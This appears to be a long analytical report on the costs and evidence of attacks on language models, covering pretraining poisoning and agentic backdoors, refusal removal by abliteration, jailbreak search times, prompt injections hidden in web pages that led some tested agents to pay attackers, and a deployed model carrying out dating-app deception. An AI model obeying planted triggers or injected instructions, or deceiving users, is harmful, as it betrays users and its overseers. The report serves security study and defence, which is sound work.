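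Filters often miss poison that looks like ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of Poison Fountain's computer code and found errors in about two-thirds of it, but 93.6 per cent of the code passed a standard filter, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code from GitHub. Less of its prose passed, between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent depending on the filter. The filters removed this prose mostly because it was formatted like technical documentation, and they removed real documentation at an even higher rate. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a quality classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality, but that attack made no attempt to disguise the poison. An attacker can test text against the public filters before planting it, so this result is weak evidence that filters would stop a real attack.

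### What poison does to the finished model

Graf and colleagues also tested whether comments could make a model favour one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

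Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, produced a much more dangerous result. They trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a program from the attacker's address. In one version, the trigger was a folder name that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything.

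With 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) obeyed this trigger at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests. Three stages of clean training after the poisoning had not removed the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's input, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so standard tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

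Attack success increased with model size in these experiments, whereas Graf and colleagues found that instruction training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The results may differ because the two teams planted different behaviors. Later training may easily overwrite a slight preference between companies, but it may never involve a rule linking a trigger to one exact command. Either trend may fail to hold for leading models, which are much larger than any of those tested.

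The strong result took about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the agent obeyed on 1.4 per cent of requests within 32 tries. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test so few documents with the more effective folder name.

These documents averaged about 200 tokens, short enough for a web comment. If each comment cost 10 cents to post and 4 per cent survived, placing 2,500 documents would cost about $6,300 and placing 500,000 would cost about $1.3 million. Hu and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. Attacking a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost 100 times as much if this kind of backdoor depends on the percentage of documents that are poisoned, but the same amount if it depends on the number.

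Poisoning is therefore a poor investment for an ordinary fraudster, who would have to pay upfront and then wait months for a developer to collect the text, train and release a model, and attract the right users. A state or a patient saboteur might accept the delay and uncertainty, since one successful attack could reach everyone who uses the agent. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict what agents can do and check risky commands before they run. These measures would also help against prompt injection, so a developer can justify them without knowing how likely poisoning is.

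### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Attackers who download a model's weights can make it stop refusing on their own. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on chosen examples, for under $200 in computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 study that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20 in fees. A provider can inspect customers' examples or withdraw the service, but it has no such control over downloaded weights.

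A newer method, abliteration, needs no training. It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, identifies the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to remove it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that the method needs a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, and that automatic tools are publicly available. If the job took ten hours on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, it would cost $20. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that this kind of edit took less computing than fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions. Many people have published edited models, so most users can download one.

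The work does not require an expert either. *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model* was written by someone who had spent little more than a month on AI safety. They got Kimi K2.5, then a leading open-weight model, to answer the harmful requests in HarmBench in great detail.

Young tested whether newer models were harder to edit, using five pairs of older and newer releases and 972 harmful prompts. After the usual kind of edit, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older model's. With a different method, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Some newer models were harder to edit, but there was no general trend. Young fixed the search for each edit at 100 trials, so an attacker who searched for longer might do better.

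Researchers have also tried to build models that resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two of these defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its refusals survive them. SEAM is meant to ruin the model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered on two standard test sets, before and after abliteration.

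| Model | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against an attack it was not designed for. TAR did better, but still failed on most AdvBench requests. The figures after abliteration count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions complied, so they apply to a persistent attacker. With only the most promising edit, the attack succeeded against TAR on 6 per cent of BeaverTails requests and 30 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 58 and 84 per cent against SEAM. On a third test set, Kuo and colleagues report the success rate of the full search against TAR as both 33 and 77 per cent, so TAR's advantage there is unclear. Their own defence, which adds simulated abliteration to the training,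 lowered success rates by 10 to 20 per cent.

Other defences have done well against the particular attack they were built to stop. Young describes one that plants decoy patterns in the model to mislead editing tools, and it cut an attack's success rate from 88.7 to 18 per cent. However, attackers can keep trying new methods on a released model and share any that work, when the defender can no longer change it. Tamper resistance may delay attackers, but a developer should not release weights on the assumption that the refusals will last. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, and warns that releasing one could be catastrophically irreversible.

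Once refusals are this cheap to remove, the danger depends mainly on what the model can do. NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The best open-weight model of June 2026 had reached step 11. An attacker who needs only the first 17 steps has little reason to pay for a jailbreak of a commercial model. As open-weight models improve, the safeguards on commercial models will keep attackers from fewer tasks.

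### Extracting part of a commercial model

People have also recovered a small part of a closed model's weights through its API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the internal state **h** has *d* numbers and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the scores are

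**z** = **W** **h**

where **W** is a table of *V* × *d* weights. *V* is usually much larger than *d*, so the scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. Someone who collects more than *d* complete sets of scores can therefore work out *d*, and can recover **W** up to an unknown change of coordinates.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The researchers estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack needed an API that let customers see the probabilities of some tokens and adjust the scores of chosen ones. OpenAI and Google restricted this access after the researchers warned them, so the prices are now mainly of historical interest.

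Even at $20, a thief would get little for the money. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an internal state of 8,192 numbers (its width), the last layer has about 1 billion parameters, or 1.5 per cent of the total, which is not enough to run the model. The layer reveals the model's width, which might interest a competitor, but a company that wants the model's abilities would learn more by training on its answers. The main lesson for providers is that offering customers a minor convenience can expose secret information.

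### Private data: expensive inference and cheap extraction

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. The strongest methods use reference models. The attacker trains some models on data that includes the record and others on data without it, then measures how well each predicts the record. If the target model's result is closer to the first group's, the record was probably in its training data.

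Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues applied this approach to language models with up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attack worked better than guessing, but its area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training record less than 70 per cent of the time.

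Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a reference model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. On a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training takes 333 hours and costs about $670. A hundred such models would cost about $67,000. For a target with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, each reference model with the same number of parameters and tokens would cost about $33 million. The attacker also needs data similar to the developer's.

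Few criminals would pay so much for an unreliable answer about whether one record was in the training data. The answer could be valuable if membership itself were sensitive, for example if a hospital had trained a small model only on the records of patients with a certain disease. It reveals little if the model was trained on much of the public web. The method is better suited to developers, who can use it to measure how much their own models reveal about their training data.

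Extracting memorised text can be far cheaper because it requires no reference models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that it had memorised word for word, at about 2 cents each. Some contained personal details. The attackers could not choose whose text appeared, so the method was better suited to collecting any personal data available than to investigating a particular person. The price applies to one weakness in a 2023 model and is a poor guide to the cost of attacking current ones. Still, the result shows that developers should test for cheap extraction first, since almost anyone could attempt it.

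People who contribute fine-tuning data may be able to poison it so that the model leaks a company's proprietary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this attack. In one test of defences, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best filter missed more than half. Writing 100 examples is cheap, but the attacker has to be accepted as a contributor and later get access to the finished model. The attack is therefore a concern mainly for companies that take training examples from strangers and combine them with confidential data.

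### Attacks that need the same machine

Some attackers try to damage a model through the hardware it runs on. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar repeatedly accessed parts of a graphics processor's memory until the electrical disturbance changed bits stored nearby. Changing one bit in an image classifier's weights could cut its accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The attacker had to run code on the same processor as the victim. Renting time on a processor may cost only a few dollars, but the attacker also needs specialist skills and has to end up on the victim's machine. Customers of a chatbot or an ordinary model API cannot carry out this attack because they cannot run their own code on its processors. Many data-centre processors have error-correcting memory, which repairs single changed bits, but turning it on slowed models by up to 10 per cent on the processor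 the researchers tested.

This attack should be a low priority for a company that runs models on its own machines. Cloud providers that let unrelated customers share a processor have more reason to worry, and error correction is a fairly cheap precaution for them. The attack might be useful for sabotage, but it offers no obvious way to make money.

### Slowing a service down

An attacker who only wants to disrupt other customers may not need to run code on the provider's machine. Many customers' requests share the same processors, and long answers use more memory and time, so researchers have looked for prompts that make a model write as much as possible. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) lengthened answers by up to 31.5 times using the model's weights and up to 18.5 times with black-box access.

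Longer answers do not necessarily delay other users. Modern servers start a new request as soon as any other finishes, so one very long answer occupies only one slot. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a strong optimised attack made up half to three-quarters of all requests to a server, yet other users waited only about 3 to 6 per cent longer for the first word of their answers.

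The delays became serious when the server ran out of the memory that holds conversations in progress. Wang and colleagues estimated how full this memory was from the speed of the server's replies, and adjusted their requests accordingly. They compared these timed attacks with attacks that sent requests at regular intervals. Each table cell gives the average wait for the first word and the attacker's bill for tokens.

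| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio, optimised prompts | 0.12 s, $1.18 | 0.13 s, $0.83 | 0.10 s, $1.17 |
| LoopLLM, optimised prompts | 1.80 s, $0.80 | 3.46 s, $0.71 | 1.07 s, $1.06 |
| ExtendAttack, prompts that prolong reasoning | 0.85 s, $0.92 | 10.55 s, $0.68 | 13.29 s, $0.85 |
| Plain prompts, timed | 11.05 s, $0.75 | 97.83 s, $0.67 | 5.31 s, $0.95 |
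| ExtendAttack, timed | 35.95 s, $0.42 | 104.50 s, $0.46 | 16.08 s, $0.86 |

Timed plain prompts caused longer delays than either kind of optimised prompt on all three models, and they cost less. On the DeepSeek model, however, ExtendAttack caused a longer delay than timed plain prompts for less money, even without special timing. The comparison with optimised prompts also favours plain prompts, because only the plain prompts were timed.

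The bills cover one processor running a fairly small model and exclude the labour of building the attack and the cost of rehearsing it on a similar server. Spreading the same model over eight processors gave the server enough spare memory to withstand the attack. A large provider has thousands of processors, so an attacker would need many accounts and much more money to cause a general slowdown. A small company with one server and a free chatbot is much easier to disrupt, and it pays for the attacker's tokens.

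Filters that look for strange text can block the optimised prompts but not the plain ones, which read like ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the memory each customer can occupy, capping the length of answers, and letting short requests go ahead of long ones waiting for space. Limits on each account are weaker, because an attacker can open several accounts. Slowing a service earns nothing directly, so the most likely attackers are extortionists, competitors and people with a grudge. A small provider should set these limits before it spends money on detecting optimised prompts.

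## What real attackers have been seen to do

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Most evidence about real attackers comes from the companies that sell models, which investigate suspicious customers, ban them and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. These cases are good evidence of what some attackers can do with a commercial model, but not of how common such attacks are.

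### Hacking with commercial models

One of the groups appears to work for the Russian state. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied email from at least eight. They reached some victims through companies that run guest wifi in hotels, a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026. People still chose the targets, but whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

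Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access codes that programmers had left inside. Running all ten machines would cost about $720 a month, assuming 10 cents an hour for each. In another break-in, an attacker used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic gives no total for the ransoms, so the profit is unknown.

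A third group, made up of Chinese speakers, targeted about 50 organisations and kept AI agents searching for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the exploit was developed with AI, the first such case it has seen. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

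Anthropic's accounts of these hacking operations mention no jailbreak. The model may have refused some requests, but many steps in an intrusion, such as testing a device for flaws or sorting many files, are also part of legitimate security work.

Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because several of the attackers already had relevant skills or backing. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates in a computing school, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic also had no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, so its judgement that the campaigns would previously have needed many skilled people is an estimate.

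Its economic argument is more convincing. The attackers mostly relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and used AI for much of the work. This use of AI lowers the cost *C* in Herley's profit condition without changing the average gain much, so some previously unprofitable targets become worth attacking.

### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

A program accesses a commercial model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to determine which customer to charge. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. From one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a search site where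 anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

The ShinyHunters affiliates also used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key saves the attacker the model fees, and the suspicious requests appear under the owner's name. In the earlier estimate for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, replacing banned accounts cost $6,600 and API fees were $330. An attacker with enough stolen keys could avoid most of both costs, although each key works only until its owner or the provider notices.

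According to Anthropic, some criminal groups now steal AI access purely to sell it. They search public code, apps and websites for keys that customers accidentally exposed. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

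Some attackers look for model servers left open to the internet. The security company Zenity set up decoy servers to attract them and describes the first results in *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. Attackers tried to run their own agents on the decoys at the owner's expense, and in one case aimed a ready-made hacking agent at a live website. They also tried to exploit some software flaws within a day of their publication. Zenity made the decoys easy to find and attack, so the results do not show how many real servers attackers have hijacked.

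### Breaches around the model

Criminals have also used prompt injection to break into the systems around AI companies' models. A Russian-speaking group that had previously sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim attacked an AI vendor. It planted instructions in the vendor's isolated system for automated evaluations, which made the system reveal the vendor's keys for several model providers. The group then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, changing the method slightly for each. Anthropic says that the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and failed in more than a dozen attempts to get it.

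This group could spread the cost of developing one method over 30 targets, which makes the attack at least partly scalable in Herley's sense. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a widely used program that passes requests to different companies' models.

Attackers also get in through software that developers install. Anthropic found criminals distributing fake versions of popular AI coding tools, including Claude Code. The fake tools stole credentials and, when victims reset them, stole the new ones too. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a worm that targeted developers through AI tools and npm, a public library of shared code.

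Insiders need none of these methods, and providers' misuse reports are unlikely to reveal them because those reports examine customers' accounts.

### Prompt injections on live websites

The evidence of harm from injections on public websites is so far weaker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid instructions in parts of the page that people do not see. One site imitated software documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with the payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

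Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four of the models made the $3 payment. Two models judged the DeBank copy legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

Zscaler reported neither the number of agents that visited the sites nor any losses by real users. The payment scam would need many victims to be worthwhile. If setting up the site and getting it into search results cost $500, the attacker would need 167 payments of $3 to break even. If agents paid as often as the 26 models Zscaler tested, about 1,080 agents with access to money would have to visit. Most agents probably cannot spend money without asking, which would raise that number. But the site also tried to cheat human programmers, so the injection may have been a cheap addition to an existing scam.

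Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported that researchers found ten injection payloads in the wild, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Criminals are clearly interested, but it is not known how common these injections are. The theft of keys from the AI vendor's evaluation system is stronger evidence that injection is worth an attacker's effort, because the system held something the attackers could use immediately. Laboratory tests usually simulate an office assistant or a browser, so they may miss attacks on systems like the vendor's.

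### Fraud and influence without a jailbreak

Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. A China-based studio used Claude to run characters on more than 20 dating apps while telling users the characters were real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio hired real people for video calls, which the model could not make.

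If each message cost a fifth of a cent, the model fees for the two weeks would be about $4,700, or 19 cents per person. If about 4 per cent of users spent $5 each, that would cover the fees. This estimate leaves out the human workers, advertising and app development, but it suggests how a model can make long conversations affordable in a fraud that earns little from each victim. Refusal training does not help much when nothing in the conversation reveals the fraud.

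More traditional scammers have used models to improve their writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who asked ChatGPT for messages that would be more engaging and sound more like a native speaker's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient and accurate.

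In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs. They ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the employees wrote much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

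However, they mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, as Huo (2026) also notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Such reports may exaggerate the campaign's success to impress them. The official denials are better evidence that the campaign reached people.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few replies or likes.

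Reach depended more on distribution than on the amount of text. Researchers measure reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. Anthropic gave category 2 to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 invented news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic examined had attracted little attention. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, an analysis from outside the AI companies, also found that some campaigns based on mass-produced AI content got little engagement.

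A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category 4 because it already had a radio station and ties to state media. It used Claude for scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which prevented the most dangerous version of the story, but the operator continued by attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

### Boko Haram's AI units

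The best evidence about terrorists' use of AI comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted the interviews. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports 57 interviews with 27 people.

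They described special AI units in both of the movement's main factions, which managed paid subscriptions to several models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models, so they passed questions up to the units or commanders. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign trainers linked to Islamic State brought laptops to one faction and taught selected members how to write prompts and jailbreak models. One session had about 30 to 50 participants.

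The models sometimes refused questions about weapons or attacks. Trained members then tried other approaches, asked the trainers for help or changed accounts. Ten subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $2,400 a year, well within the $10,000 budget of RAND's second category. But the units also had outside instructors, fighters who could test the advice, and people whose job was to use the models. A test with one novice and one account would leave out most of these advantages.

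Former members said that AI had helped them make stronger explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters. Juelich did not measure the uplift or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The group may have credited AI for improvements that came from experience or from the same foreign trainers. Some advice was also dangerous to follow. The Decoder recounts how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

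Much of the training took place before the current models existed, and the study did not test whether the same jailbreaks still work. However, Juelich notes a more recent test, which the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026. Its investigators got workable plans for terrorist attacks from each of four chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

Other extremist groups besides Boko Haram also share their methods. DW quotes staff of Moonshot, which monitors online extremism and is unrelated to the AI company of that name. They saw extremists exchange prompts and links to conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Lohn's estimate for 100,000 attackers would be too optimistic for groups that share methods like this.

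CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that terrorists often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. Boko Haram followed this pattern, mostly using AI to try to improve conventional attacks. But some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, so its current methods don't reliably predict its future aims.

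### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. It is common and legitimate when the better model's owner permits it. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it secretly on a large scale, through accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys. The table gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) that Anthropic attributes to each company.

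| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At an assumed 2 cents each, Alibaba's exchanges would cost about $3 million, which is more than RAND's third category of attacker could afford but within the fourth's budget. Stolen cards and keys would reduce the cost. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models, so it gained far more than was gained in the attack that recovered a model's last layer for under $20.

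The companies spread their requests over many accounts. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, about 55 per account. A limit on each account would hardly affect traffic spread so thinly. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, so it gained a service to sell as well as training data.

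The attackers wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, which is useful for training, and did not need Claude to give dangerous answers. One company tested over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The search resembles FAR.AI's method for finding jailbreaks, although the aim is different.

Zhipu's behaviour suggests that safeguards can drive an attacker to models it thinks are less protected, as the "weakest-target" game predicts. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards reduced the value of the answers. It then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

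Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covered distillation, and OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025. The evidence that distillation happens is therefore stronger than the evidence for Anthropic's figure for any one company.

### What providers cannot see

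Each provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages and combine them with websites and social media. The dating studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have found both the Central African and Latin American operations from its own accounts alone. Anthropic linked the Central African case to Politology, a Russian influence organisation, and OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind the Latin American campaign.

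Providers also find some kinds of misuse more easily than others. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share among all malicious hackers who use AI could be much lower. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 malicious users write malware and the provider catches half of them, but it catches only one in 20 of the other 800, who ask questions that look innocent. Malware writers would then make up 71 per cent of the 140 people banned, though they are only 20 per cent of the malicious users.

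Careless attackers are probably overrepresented too, because a careful attacker whom nobody reports may never appear in the data. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the Android apps had exposed the address of one of their own servers and several passwords. Other cases begin with tips from outsiders, as when a group investigating Russian influence alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation.

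People who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a provider. This gap matters most for requests that commercial safeguards block, because being blocked gives people a reason to switch to open-weight models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have escaped detection or found older or open-weight models good enough. Fable was also on sale for only part of the period.

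Security companies such as Zscaler and Zenity sell protection, so they have a financial reason to emphasise threats. AI companies can use frightening cases to argue for rules that suit them, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures, so the overall direction of the bias is uncertain. Interviews such as Juelich's do not depend on what AI companies detect or on their commercial interests, but former fighters may misremember or exaggerate.

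### How these cases differ from the research

The table compares some of the best-documented cases. "None reported" means only that the published accounts mention no jailbreak.

| Attacker | Access to models | Jailbreak | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Own accounts and stolen keys | None reported | Data for extortion |
| Lone political activist | Stolen keys | None reported | Entry to at least 14 organisations |
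| Dating-app studio | Accounts through resellers | Unnecessary | Payments from users |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Accounts through VPNs | None reported | False claims that drew official denials |
| Boko Haram | Paid subscriptions | For some requests | Reported improvements in weapons and tactics |
| Alibaba | Thousands of fraudulent accounts | Prompts to reveal reasoning | Training data |

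None of these attackers is known to have used a model's weights or gradients to compute an attack. That agrees with the pre-2025 finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers used simple tactics, but it is weak evidence about whether attackers compute such attacks on private machines.

Many published attacks on language models may never be used, but we cannot tell how many from these cases, because attackers may use a jailbreak without anyone recording it.

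Stolen access looks particularly neglected. Most experiments that estimate the cost of attacks assume that attackers pay their own fees, and few consider how attackers obtain accounts. Researchers could measure how long a leaked key keeps working, what it sells for, and how much suspicious use a provider tolerates from an established customer before intervening. Those testing safeguards could give a team several accounts, a shared collection of jailbreaks and a coach, since Boko Haram apparently had all three. The cases also suggest testing prompt injection more on evaluation systems and other automated tools that hold valuable keys, where one success can give an attacker the means to attack many other companies.

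## How attack costs rise and fall over time

Every price for an attack goes out of date, because providers improve their safeguards and attackers find cheaper methods.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) roughly measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The table adds two later results on cyberattacks, one for GPT-5.5 from The Decoder and one for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's system card.

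| Model | Requests | Expert time | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A publicly known attack still worked |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The expert had to develop a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | AISI could not verify OpenAI's final repairs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | Testers had inside information |

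Each search time depends partly on luck. If search times vary like the wait for a random event, and the first two models were equally hard to break, the chance of finding one jailbreak within ten minutes and the other only after seven hours would be less than 1 per cent, so the improvement was probably real. The results for the second model and GPT-5.5 are too close to rank, and they concern different kinds of request.

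An equally skilled outsider would probably need more time than AISI's testers did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policy, and its verdict on each message. They found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

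OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. With the best jailbreak they found, the model at first solved 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI's repairs. AISI's experts still found other jailbreaks within hours. A defender's spending is therefore a poor estimate of an attacker's cost, because the defender keeps searching after the first success, while an attacker can stop there.

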